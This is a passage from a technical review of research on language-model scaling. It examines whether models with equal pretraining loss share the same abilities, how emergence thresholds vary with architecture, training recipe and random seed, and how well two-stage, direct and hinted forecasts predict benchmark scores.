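For facts recalled from memory, the lines relating score to loss matched for looped and non-looped models. On questions about a passage and on mathematics problems, the looped model scored better at any given loss, and the gap was largest for simple reasoning. Some of these comparisons require extending the lines, because a looped model reaches losses that the same layers used once do not. The pairs with nearly equal loss in the table don't require this. Straight lines also can't show a flat stretch, so the plots test the single-curve claim but not the threshold claim.

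The researchers produced much the same effect without looping by adding a term to the 24-layer model's training objective that made successive blocks of four layers develop similar parameters. Perplexity was 7.38, against 7.40 with ordinary training, but the score on mathematics problems rose from 29.3% to 36.4% and the score on simple reasoning from 47.5% to 57.2%. The score on recalling facts from memory rose by only 1.3 points.

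This experiment is harder to reconcile with the single-curve claim than the looped models are, because the two models have the same number of layers and parameters and learned from the same data. The size of the effect is uncertain. With blocks of six layers, perplexity was exactly 7.40 and the gain on mathematics problems was only 1.7 points, which could be within the normal variation between training runs, but the gain on simple reasoning was 8.3 points.

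### Attention heads in GLM-4.5

Developers of much larger models have also noticed differences in ability at equal loss. One example comes from Zhipu AI, with which two of the threshold paper's four authors were affiliated. Its 2025 report with Tsinghua University, *GLM-4.5*, describes a mixture-of-experts model with 355 billion parameters, 32 billion of them active. The designers gave it 2.5 times the usual number of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that gather information from elsewhere in the text. They found that the extra heads didn't improve training loss but consistently improved scores on MMLU and BBH, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks.

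The GLM-4.5 team gives no figures for this comparison, so the improvement may be small. It still matters for the threshold claim because Du and colleagues found a threshold on four tests, including MMLU. If the observation is right, changing the number of attention heads can change a model's MMLU score without changing its loss. One possible reason is that extra heads make it easier for the model to attend back to the lettered options and match an answer to its letter, but nobody has tested this.

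### Weight decay and later training

Weight decay is a setting that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step. Developers usually set it to 0.1, and researchers who tune it generally choose the value that gives the lowest pretraining loss. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) tested whether that value also gives the best model after fine-tuning. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks.

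Within each group of models, size, architecture and training data were the same. Lower loss tended to go with better results after fine-tuning, but there were clear exceptions. The best example is a group of OLMo-2 models with about 1.5 billion parameters, each trained on 210 billion tokens:

| Weight decay | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6088 |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 |

On average over six reasoning tasks, both models with more weight decay did better after fine-tuning than the model with the lowest loss, and the model with a weight decay of 0.3 did best. The difference in loss between the first and last rows is as large as the increase the Hoffmann formula gives for cutting the training data of a model this size from 210 billion to about 70 billion tokens.

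In four of the five groups of models, the weight decay that gave the best results on these reasoning tasks was higher than the one that gave the lowest loss. In the fifth group, they were the same. The groups were small, with as few as three models, so the exact optimum is uncertain. Han and colleagues also found a general advantage for more weight decay when they varied the learning rate and other settings.

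They found that a linear probe could more easily read a text's topic or sentiment from the representations of models trained with more weight decay. Liu and colleagues measured something similar on artificial text, but these models were trained on ordinary text and were far from the lowest possible loss. Du and colleagues can therefore no longer dismiss differences after fine-tuning as occurring only near that minimum.

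The distinction between prompting and fine-tuning still applies, because Han and colleagues' results concern how well a model learns from further training rather than what it can do beforehand. But the results complicate the finding by Snell and colleagues that fine-tuning shifts a threshold by the same amount for all models at a given loss. Snell and colleagues tested models from one family, trained with one recipe. If weight decay affects how much a model gains from fine-tuning, the shift could also depend on the recipe.

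### Why other studies found little effect of architecture

These results seem to conflict with *LLMs on the Line*, in which changing the architecture and optimizer settings hardly moved the curve relating training loss to task loss. They also seem to conflict with *Small-Scale Experiments*, whose models followed shared curves even when the researchers chose architectural details at random. Differences in what the studies tested help reconcile their results.

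Studies disagree in good part because they use different tests. Much of the evidence that architecture is unimportant comes from HellaSwag and similar common-sense tests, and Nakamura and colleagues also found that HellaSwag scores followed loss. But models with equal loss scored differently on mathematics, programming and chains of assignments. Loss predicted factual recall well for looped models but not in Jelassi and colleagues' comparison of dense and mixture-of-experts models.

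The models trained for the earlier studies had at most 420 million parameters, usually too few to solve many GSM8K problems, which limited the differences those studies could have found. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Saunshi and colleagues found large differences with a network of only four layers.

The choice between task loss and accuracy matters less than one might expect. Nakamura and colleagues found their U-shaped curve in task loss too, so the curve isn't just an effect of all-or-nothing scoring. A small difference in task loss can still become a large one in accuracy, and *LLMs on the Line* used task loss. But averaging is more likely to hide differences, since the gaps between architectures in that paper were small on average but larger on some individual tests.

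In a dense transformer, storage and computation per token largely grow together as the model gets larger, so models of different sizes can reach the same loss with a similar balance of facts and reasoning. Extra experts add storage without much computation, and looping adds computation without storage, so models with these changes can reach the same loss with a different balance. This would explain why LLaMA and Pythia models of different sizes followed shared curves, while looped and mixture-of-experts models do not.

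The balance between storage and computation can't explain every case, because it isn't changed by weight decay, the learning rate, or the extra training term that made layers more alike. These settings seem to affect which patterns a model learns from the same text. Researchers don't yet have one measure that predicts the effects of all of them, and the conflicting results on flatness suggest that flatness alone isn't enough.

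### How far to narrow the single-curve claim

Du and colleagues limit their claim that size doesn't matter at equal loss to models with the same architecture. For mixture-of-experts models, having the same architecture has to include using the same proportion of experts per token. Otherwise, adding experts could count as just an increase in size, and the claim would be false.

The claim must also be limited to models that share a training recipe, including the training objective, the learning rate and probably weight decay. The experiments by Du and colleagues largely meet this condition, so the later results don't contradict their measurements. Du and colleagues also list training algorithms among the factors they did not consider, and the later results show that this limitation matters.

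Under these conditions, the claim is well supported for dense models that answer from a prompt, especially on common-sense tests. The support is weaker for mathematics, where it rests largely on Du and colleagues' three long runs and the OpenLLaMA models that Snell and colleagues tested. The claim doesn't extend to performance after fine-tuning unless the models also share a training recipe.

The threshold claim needs at least the same limits, because GSM8K and MMLU are among the tests on which architecture seems to matter most. A threshold measured on dense models may not apply to a mixture-of-experts model trained on the same text. Thresholds may also differ between mixture-of-experts models. According to the *GLM-4.5* report, Kimi K2 uses about 2% of its routed experts for each token, DeepSeek-V3 3% and GLM-4.5 5%. Nakamura and colleagues' results suggest that differences in this proportion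 can change mathematical ability at equal loss, so each design could have its own threshold on GSM8K.

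## Differences between training runs that vary only in random seed

Runs with the same data, architecture and training recipe can still differ in their random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices, mainly the initial values of the parameters and the order of the training text. Du and colleagues did only one long training run per model size, so their results can't show how much a threshold varies with the seed.

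The agreement that Du and colleagues found among three runs makes a very erratic threshold unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the threshold is fixed or only shared by most runs. Suppose that scores start to rise near a loss of 2.2 in 80% of runs, and at a clearly different loss in the rest. The probability that scores would start to rise near 2.2 in all three runs is then 0.8³, or 51%, and a plot of those runs would look like evidence for a fixed threshold. Even if only half of all runs behaved this way, all three would do so one time in eight.

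### Success and failure at the same size

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that sudden jumps reflect a gradual change in the odds of success. They trained small transformers to add numbers, with 200 seeds at each size. The training problems had up to 35 digits and the test problems had 40, so a model could pass only by learning a procedure that works beyond the lengths it was trained on. To make this feasible, the models wrote the answer from the last digit to the first, with markers to show which digits belonged together.

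At many sizes the results formed two clusters, with some runs able to add the longer numbers and others mostly unable to. As the models grew, the share of runs scoring above 20% rose gradually, as did the average score of those runs, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Someone who trained one model per size would probably see that jump and conclude that the ability requires a certain size. Successful runs did appear abruptly between two layers and three. Zhao and colleagues take three layers to be the minimum size for learning the procedure, and it is well below the size at which most runs succeed.

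They also trained models to count, with 250 seeds per size. By choosing the seeds, they could produce scores that rose almost linearly with model size or scores that jumped. Over some range of widths, the average score fell as models grew because a smaller share of runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept getting better. A decline with scale in a handful of single runs could therefore reflect a lower chance of success rather than larger models being worse at the task.

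When Zhao and colleagues rescored the addition models by the highest loss on any token of the answer, the results still fell into two clusters. That metric is continuous, so all-or-nothing scoring alone does not explain the clusters.

### Two peaks on MMLU, one peak in training loss

Training a large language model hundreds of times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters. They replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output head (the part that turns the network's internal numbers into token probabilities) with random values, then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU training questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture, with different random values each time.

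When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored close to 0% on the test, which is below chance, because the models weren't giving valid answers. When they made up 10%, the runs split into one group near 0% and another at 25% or above. When they made up more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around chance or better. The split therefore mostly reflects whether a run learned the answer format, though the best runs also recovered some knowledge.

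With 10% MMLU data, the distribution of loss on the test answers across the 80 runs also had more than one peak. Zhao and colleagues checked this with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from the closest distribution with a single peak. If the true distribution had one peak, a gap as large as theirs would arise less than once in a thousand times (p < 0.001). The training loss of the same runs had one smooth peak, so they conclude that the clusters on MMLU do not come merely from ordinary variation in training loss.

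That conclusion goes a little too far, because the 80 runs had losses that formed a single peak but were not identical. If a fixed threshold lay in the middle of that peak, runs with losses above it would fail and runs with losses below it would succeed, producing two clusters of MMLU scores. This requires scores to jump at the threshold. If they only started to climb there, the runs would form one cluster at the bottom with a tail of higher scores. A plot of each run's MMLU score against its training loss would separate the two explanations, but Zhao and colleagues don't provide one.

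The experiment also differs from ordinary pretraining because all 80 runs inherited most of their parameters from one finished model. The results therefore show how reliably a damaged model relearns a skill. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored around chance or better in every run with 10% MMLU data, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to its size. But they trained it for five passes over the data and the smaller model for only two, so the extra training may explain part of the difference.

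### Two rules that fit the same examples

A third experiment from the same work comes closest to showing opposite abilities at equal loss. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions, again with 80 seeds per setting. The correct English rule is to move the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler but wrong rule is to move the first auxiliary in the sentence.

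All the question examples in the training data fitted both rules, so a model that learned either one would get practically every familiar question right. Only unfamiliar sentences would show which rule it had learned. On those, most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Three-layer models' scores clustered around 70%, which suggests that the smaller models applied neither rule consistently.

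This is good evidence that models can do equally well on familiar text and still behave differently on unfamiliar text. Zhao and colleagues made the examples ambiguous on purpose, so it is less clear how often this happens in ordinary pretraining, where the text is so varied that a wrong rule usually makes some predictions worse.

### When abilities appear in Pythia models

The best resource for evidence from full pretraining runs on ordinary text is a set of extra Pythia models that van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released with *PolyPythias*. There are ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with 154 checkpoints per run. The seed changes both the initial parameters and how documents are shuffled and packed into batches.

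Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used these runs in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* to find out when simple abilities appear. One ability was copying a string. For example, the prompt lists the digits 1 to 9, then repeats them up to 8, and the model has to supply the 9. The other abilities were repeating part of a word seen earlier in the prompt, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. The researchers counted an ability as present from the first checkpoint at which the correct token was the model's most likely prediction.

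Models of the same size trained with different random seeds learned to copy at points scattered throughout training. Some runs of the smaller models never learned to, but all ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models acquired the abilities earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next, so the jump appears even when the measure doesn't count only the top prediction.

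The timing is approximate. After the first thousand steps, the checkpoints are 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart, so "abrupt" means within that interval. Baherwani and colleagues also used a single prompt for each ability and found that other prompts gave different times, so some of the scatter may come from the choice of prompt.

### Copying attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint

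An attention head's pattern is the set of weights that determine how much information it takes from each earlier token. To copy a string, for example, one head can attend to the previous token, and another can use that information to find the matching place in the first copy and read the token that came next. In the Pythia models, heads like these spread their attention almost evenly until about the time the ability appeared, when they developed these patterns.

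That could be a coincidence, so Baherwani and colleagues intervened:

1. They ran the prompt through the first checkpoint that had the ability and recorded every head's attention pattern.
2. They ran the same prompt through the preceding checkpoint, which lacked the ability, but forced one head to use its recorded pattern. Everything else in the older network stayed the same.
3. They repeated this for each head and ranked the heads by how much the change raised the probability of the correct token.
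4. They then replaced the patterns of the top 16 heads together.

The older checkpoint recovered most of the ability. Evidently it could already use the right information once its heads attended to the right positions, but it had not learned which positions those were. Single heads were not enough, because the attention patterns complement one another.

This is strong evidence that attention patterns are a cause of the jump on these prompts, but the measured effect is probably somewhat overstated because Baherwani and colleagues chose the 16 heads for helping on the same prompt they used for the test. Different copying prompts rely on some of the same heads, but far from all. In the 410-million-parameter models, the overlap between heads chosen for different prompts was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.05 for heads chosen at random.

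Results on an artificial task suggest why the timing varies. A small transformer had to predict 16 bits, each of which depended on three of 16 earlier bits. The loss on each output bit stayed flat, then fell sharply as attention heads learned to attend to the correct positions. Biasing attention towards those positions from the start made the model learn almost immediately. Without this bias, models trained with different seeds learned the bits in different orders.

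The different orders matter for the threshold claim because two runs can have the same loss but different abilities. The loss on each bit is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, until the model learns it, and almost zero afterwards. Two runs that have each learned eight of the 16 bits therefore have the same average loss on them, 0.35 nats, even if they have learned different bits. All the bits are equally frequent, so nothing imposes the fixed order that Michaud and colleagues' quantization model assumes. Models trained on real text could likewise learn similarly useful abilities in different orders.

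*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) gives some evidence that runs with different seeds acquire tasks in roughly the same order. In models of six sizes with three seeds each, the step at which a run acquired a hard task typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps between seeds, but in every case the easy tasks still came early and the hard tasks late.

### Whether the runs had equal loss

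Zhao and colleagues compare finished runs of the same size, and Baherwani and colleagues measure time in training steps. Neither group compares runs at matched loss, so a run that acquired an ability late could have done so because it reached the necessary loss late.

However, most runs of the same size should have nearly equal loss at a given step. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats across five seeds of a 50-million-parameter model trained on 6 billion tokens. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.008 for a 300-million-parameter model trained on only 200 million tokens.

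The Hoffmann formula predicts that a Pythia model's loss falls by roughly 0.0015 nats every 100 steps around step 10,000, when the model has processed about 21 billion tokens. A difference of 0.0027 nats between runs therefore corresponds to about 180 steps. If copying appeared at a fixed loss, runs of one size that learned it around that time should mostly do so within a few hundred steps of each other, or at neighbouring checkpoints. This is hard to reconcile with copying appearing at points scattered throughout training, so the seed probably changes the loss at which these abilities appear.

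There are two reasons for caution. First, loss falls much more slowly near the end of a run, where the same 0.0027 nats corresponds to about 5,500 steps, so a small model that seems never to learn an ability may have only just missed a fixed loss threshold. Second, runs of the same size don't always have similar losses. Van der Wal and colleagues found sudden spikes in training loss in two 410-million-parameter runs, which were also the only runs at any size whose test accuracy was clearly out of line with the others.

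### What seeds change in larger models

Apart from those two runs, van der Wal and colleagues describe training as largely stable, with consistent accuracy across seeds at each model size. This is compatible with the scattered timing of single abilities, because averaging over many questions hides differences on individual ones. Two seeds agreed only moderately on individual answers, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

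*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the token probabilities of models trained from five seeds at each size. Between roughly steps 256 and 2,000, the models' predictions became less alike, even though their loss kept falling. They differed most on rare tokens, which contribute little to average loss but could matter a great deal for a specific ability. Later in training, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest models ended about as different as they began. Results from small Pythia models may therefore overstate how much the seed matters at the sizes where MMLU and GSM8K scores begin to rise.

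Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) provide the closest evidence at those sizes in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the initial parameters and keeping the data order the same.

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, lettered format | 25.9% | 0.57 |
| MMLU, cloze format | 37.5% | 0.22 |
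| GSM8K | 4.1% | 0.41 |
| TriviaQA | 42.7% | 0.45 |
| HellaSwag | 70.1% | 0.21 |

The scores are from the end of training, and the standard deviations, in percentage points, are averages over the run. The ten models were still at chance on lettered MMLU. The score of a single 13-billion-parameter model trained on the same data mixture jumped at around 800 billion tokens. The Hoffmann formula gives a loss of about 2.15 at the end of the ten runs and about 2.03 at the larger model's jump, so the repeated runs ended before the most informative part of the curve.

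GSM8K is more informative because scores had just begun to rise. The runs' scores varied by about as much as chance alone would produce on a test of 1,319 questions. If each run either had or lacked the ability, we would expect some scores near zero and others well above 4%. These results are only weak evidence against a large effect of the seed on GSM8K, because giving the same answer to every question can score 2.6%, and the models barely exceeded that.

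Scores can vary more between seeds when the models are smaller. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds. Benchmark scores varied by 2 to 4 percentage points, while perplexity was relatively stable. The scores still varied substantially when the data order was fixed. Differences of this size can distort a comparison of two architectures, but they are much smaller than the gap in scores between a model that has an ability and one that lacks it.

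### Loss as a measure of the odds

The threshold in Du and colleagues' formula is a single number, η. The results on seeds suggest replacing it with a distribution, in which each run has its own threshold. If these thresholds follow a bell curve with average η and standard deviation σ, then

share of runs with the ability at loss L = Φ((η − L)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose η is 2.2 and σ is 0.05. At a loss of 2.25, 16% of runs would have the ability, at 2.2 half would, and at 2.15 the share would be 84%. The average over many runs would rise smoothly even if every single run jumped. When σ is close to zero, the formula becomes the fixed threshold again.

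On this reading, loss determines only the probability that a model has an ability. By the Hoffmann formula, lowering the loss from 2.25 to 2.15 takes about 3.6 times the compute, so a run that acquires an ability at 2.25 could need less than a third of the compute of one that acquires it at 2.15. Yet three runs with thresholds a few hundredths of a nat apart could easily appear to share one threshold.

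The evidence favours the probabilistic reading for copying and similar abilities in small models, but the question is still open for MMLU and GSM8K. The retrained Qwen models show that, under certain conditions, chance can decide whether a run learns the answer format. However, nobody has measured σ for either test in full pretraining runs, and it may be small enough to ignore.

### An experiment that would decide

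For a direct test, researchers would train perhaps 20 models of the same size on the same data, each with a different seed, until all or nearly all had passed the expected loss threshold. They would save checkpoints often near that threshold and measure every model's loss on the same held-out text. They would then compare task scores at equal loss rather than at equal steps, interpolating between checkpoints where necessary.

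If the loss threshold is fixed, all 20 runs should start to improve at the same loss, apart from measurement error. Under the probabilistic reading, some runs should be at chance while others with the same loss are clearly above it, and the share above chance should grow as loss falls. If all 20 runs agreed, the share of runs that behave differently would be below 14% with 95% confidence, whereas agreement among only three runs would put the limit at 63%.

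Scores also fluctuate between checkpoints within a run, so *Signal and Noise* (2025) averages each run's scores over several late checkpoints before comparing seeds. Near a threshold, averaging over a few neighbouring checkpoints would also work, as long as their losses are close. Testing each run on both the lettered and cloze formats of MMLU would show whether the seed affects knowledge or only the ability to answer by letter.

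A second set of runs at another model size would test the probabilistic form of the single-curve claim. If loss alone sets the odds of success, the share of runs that succeed at a given loss should be the same at both sizes. A higher share among the larger models would mean that size matters apart from its effect on loss. This could happen, since Baherwani and colleagues suspect that more attention heads give a model more chances to find the right pattern.

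The cost explains why nobody has done this. Allen-Zhu (2026), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, estimates that training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens costs roughly $100,000, and spent the budget on different learning rates instead of repeated seeds. At the same price per operation, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens would cost about $50,000. That should be enough to pass the MMLU threshold on data like OLMo's, where scores on lettered answer choices rose above chance after about 400 billion tokens. Twenty such runs would cost about a million dollars, and adding a second model size would roughly double that.

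The extra Pythia checkpoints are public, and Baherwani and colleagues have already identified when copying and the other simpler abilities appear in each run. Measuring the loss of the checkpoints on either side of each jump would give an estimate of σ at five model sizes without any new training.

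## Forecasting an ability before the threshold is reached

If thresholds vary between runs, even a well-measured threshold gives only a range of losses at which to expect an ability. That range can still help a developer planning a larger model with the same architecture, data and training recipe, because the scaling law gives a rough estimate of the compute needed to reach it.

Finding a threshold that no model has crossed is much harder. Models whose loss is still above the threshold determine only the flat part of the bent line that Snell and colleagues fitted. Their scores don't determine the slope after the bend, and they show only that the threshold is lower than any loss reached so far. The threshold could be just below the best model's loss, far below it, or even below the irreducible loss, in which case no model would ever reach it.

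### The two-stage forecast

A two-stage forecast goes from compute to loss, and then from loss to task performance. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, began by rewriting the Hoffmann formula in terms of compute C and M, the number of training tokens per parameter. Since C = 6ND and D = MN, a model has √(C/6M) parameters and √(CM/6) tokens. If loss falls at the same rate with parameters as with tokens, the formula becomes

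L(C, M) = E + (a·M^s + b·M^(−s)) · C^(−s)

where E is the irreducible loss and a, b and s are fitted constants. The forecast then has three steps:

1. Train a set of small models, measure their loss on held-out text, and fit E, a, b and s.
2. Measure the models' error rates on the tests and fit the curve error = ε − k·*e*^(−γL). Here ε is the error rate at very high loss, and k and γ determine how errors fall as the loss does.
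3. Put the planned compute and tokens per parameter into the first formula, and the resulting loss into the second.

M matters because developers often train small models on far more text than is optimal for the training compute, so that the models are cheaper to run. If s is 0.15, a model trained on 32 times the optimal number of tokens per parameter needs about 2.4 times the minimum compute to reach a given loss.

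Gadre and colleagues fitted the loss formula to five small runs and used it to predict the losses of two models that took about 300 times as much compute to train. To predict error rates, they added a sixth run, of a model with 1.4 billion parameters. This let them predict the average error of a model with 6.9 billion parameters to within one percentage point, using about a twentieth of its training compute.

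This is impressive, but it isn't a forecast of emergence. The average covered only 17 of the 46 available tests. On each of those, at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored 10 or more points above chance, so the selection excluded every test with a threshold that such small models could not reach. Averaging can also hide an unexpected gain on a single test, since a gain of 17 points on one of the 17 tests raises the average by only one point. Gadre and colleagues acknowledge that error on individual tasks can be difficult to predict.

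A second version of the forecast uses task loss, which is the model's loss on the correct answers, instead of loss on general text. Meta used this version for Llama 3, and *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) developed it with a series, or ladder, of small models. The first stage predicts task loss from the training budget, and the second converts task loss into accuracy, which Meta did with an S-shaped curve. The second stage should be more reliable than a conversion from pretraining loss, because accuracy depends less on the training corpus at equal task loss than at equal pretraining loss.

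The task-loss version is also useful below the threshold, because task loss usually keeps falling while accuracy is flat. A developer can therefore fit the first stage using models that fail the test. The second stage still needs models that pass it, because a flat stretch doesn't show where the S-shaped curve will start to rise. A developer who has no such models can fit the second stage to other developers' models, as Held (2026) did for Delphi, an open series of models that all scored at chance on the test. The accuracy of that curve depends on how closely the two sets of training data match.

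### How small errors grow

Near the irreducible loss, a small error in the estimated threshold causes a large error in the predicted compute. With the Hoffmann coefficients, the irreducible loss is 1.69, and the excess loss above it falls as C^(−0.154) when developers divide compute C optimally between model size and training data. If the true threshold is *d* below the expected one, the required compute is larger than predicted by a factor of (x / (x − *d*))^(1/0.154), where x is the excess loss at the expected threshold.

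| Expected threshold | Excess loss | Extra compute if the true threshold is 0.02 lower | Extra compute if it is 0.05 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.51 | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 2.0 | 0.31 | 1.5 times | 3 times |
| 1.8 | 0.11 | 3.7 times | 51 times |

Reading a threshold off a plot can easily introduce an error of 0.02 nats. That error hardly matters at a loss of 2.2, but at 1.8 it could determine whether a developer can afford the model. Forecasts are therefore much less certain for abilities that appear late in training than for those in the published experiments, even if the thresholds are measured equally well.

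The calculation also treats the irreducible loss as known, but it has to be estimated. *Small-Scale Experiments* compared scaling laws fitted to separate samples of 128 runs, with models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The laws agreed near the data but diverged further out because their estimates of the irreducible loss varied greatly. The researchers extrapolated successfully over about one order of magnitude and advise against trusting the laws much further.

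They found that the quality of the first stage depends above all on tuning settings such as the learning rate. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they saw no scaling law. With 64, they saw one, but it extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models are especially sensitive to these settings, which may explain why many earlier scaling laws from small models failed. The search takes relatively little compute, since one run with a billion parameters uses about as much as 65,000 runs with 4 million.

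### How often such forecasts work

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* re-examined all 46 tests from Gadre and colleagues' experiments. On 18 (39%), performance followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, was too noisy to describe, showed no trend, or rose along an S-shaped curve.

Results on the same test could differ between studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' models but improved cleanly in a second set of models, which were tested with a different number of answer options. Scores on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the first set but not in the second, whose losses covered too narrow a range. A missing trend may therefore mean only that nobody has trained models over a wide enough range of losses.

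Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are much more optimistic. They leave out loss and predict scores directly from compute:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is the score, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 1. A and α are constants for each test. If one model scores 10% and another with ten times the compute scores 20%, the law gives 32% after another tenfold increase. The success rates measured with PassUntil followed a curve of the same shape, with model size in place of compute.

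The Apple researchers trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They fitted each method to runs that used at most 6 × 10^21 FLOPs, then predicted the scores of runs that used up to 6.7 times as much compute.

| Method | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Direct power law | 1.5 |
| Direct law with one bend | 2.0 |
| Two-stage, straight line from task loss to accuracy | 4.4 |
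| Two-stage, S-shaped curve from task loss to accuracy | 4.7 |

Krajewski and colleagues attribute the larger errors of two-stage forecasts to compounding, since the second stage amplifies any mistake in the first. That is probably part of the reason, but Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, found large errors even without a first stage. They used an S-shaped curve to predict accuracy on 66 tests from the true loss of each future checkpoint, and the predictions were still off by 3.6 points on average. A neural network they trained to forecast accuracy was off by only 2.0 points. It received no future losses, but it did receive the individual token losses and the scores from the first fifth of each run.

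Their most telling comparison is between two simpler versions of that network, one that received only a run's earlier scores and one that also received its average loss. Adding the average loss made the forecasts worse on 8 of the 10 main tests. Loss may therefore add little to what a model's scores already show once those scores have begun to move. The S-shaped curve's errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new random seeds of familiar models, which is to be expected if the training data changes the link between loss and ability.

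The 39% figure and Apple's small errors are less contradictory than they seem. The 39% is the share of tests that one particular kind of curve fits well. An S-shaped rise counts as irregular under that measure, but Apple's law can describe it. The 46 tests also include many unusual tasks from BIG-Bench, while the Apple researchers chose 12 popular benchmarks and included mathematics and code in their training text. When they trained on ordinary web text alone, scores on mathematics and code stayed at chance.

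Krajewski and colleagues at Apple fitted their law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. Suppose that one model answers one of 1,319 questions correctly and another, trained with ten times the compute, answers five. The law would then predict a score of 7% after a further thousandfold increase in compute. If the smaller model had answered one more question correctly by luck, the prediction would be only 3%. The researchers state that reliable extrapolation begins only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks. Their method can therefore predict how an ability will improve after it appears, but not when it will appear.

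The best-known successful forecast has the same limit. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average performance on HumanEval, a programming test, from models trained with about a thousandth of its compute, but those models could already solve some of the problems.

### Giving weaker models help

Fine-tuning on a task moves its threshold to a higher loss, and the shift grows with the amount of fine-tuning data. Snell and colleagues turned this into a forecasting method. They fine-tuned checkpoints of the OpenLLaMA model with 3 billion parameters on different amounts of task data, and fitted the threshold as

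η(n) = k·(log n)^p + c

where n is the number of training examples and k, p and c are constants. Setting n to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the threshold without fine-tuning. Subsets of a few hundred examples are especially informative because they are closest to that case.

On all four tests, the prediction was within 0.1 nats of the threshold that the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models later showed. To see how early the method works, the researchers removed the most capable checkpoints step by step until the predictions failed.

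| Test | Compute of the first model above the threshold, relative to the best model used for the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

The method forecast an ability that the models used for it essentially lacked, but only a short way ahead. It would not have reached from one PaLM model to the next, since neighbouring models in that family differ in size by a factor of eight or nine. The standard for success is also generous, because by the Hoffmann formula, lowering the loss by 0.1 nats, from 2.2 to 2.1, takes about four times the compute, as much as the longest lead in the table. Many of the predictions were considerably closer than that. However, Snell and colleagues compared several versions of the formula on these same four tests, so the method may do somewhat worse on new ones.

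They also tried a harder case, the programming test APPS, on which even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model solved only 0.16% of problems. The method put the threshold about 0.15 nats below that model's loss, which they estimated corresponds to a model of roughly 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). No such model exists, so the prediction can't be checked. The example shows that fine-tuning makes the ability appear earlier on a difficult task too.

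Helping a model during the test itself can give much earlier warning. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made tests easier by degrees, using a hint level H that is zero for the original test. They tried three kinds of hint:

- **Truncation** shows the model the first part of a worked solution.
- **Masking** shows the whole solution with a share of its words hidden at random.
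- **Logit mixing** combines the model's scores for each possible next token with those of a stronger model, the teacher, and H sets the teacher's weight.

A hint acts much like extra compute. On GSM8K, the Delphi models stayed close to zero without hints until about 10^22 FLOPs. When they could see half the words of a solution, every model from 9 × 10^18 FLOPs upwards scored above 7%. The researchers fitted one formula to all the results for a family of models:

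accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) · S(β₁·log₁₀ C + β₂·H + β₃))

S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, A and B are its upper and lower limits after rescaling, and F is the score that weak models stay at. The β terms are fitted constants, and β₂/β₁ is the number of tenfold increases in compute that one unit of hint replaces. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test. The curve is flat and then rises, like that of Du and colleagues, but it is plotted against compute instead of loss.

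The largest Delphi model was trained with 10^23 FLOPs and scored 25.9% on GSM8K. Van Adrichem and colleagues predicted this score to within 3 points using logit mixing and models trained with at most 10^20 FLOPs. That is a thousandth of the largest model's compute and about a hundredth of the compute at which scores first rose above the floor. A standard curve fitted to the same models without hints gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10^22 FLOPs reduced the error only to 12 points. Fine-tuning had previously given a 3.9-fold lead in compute on GSM8K.

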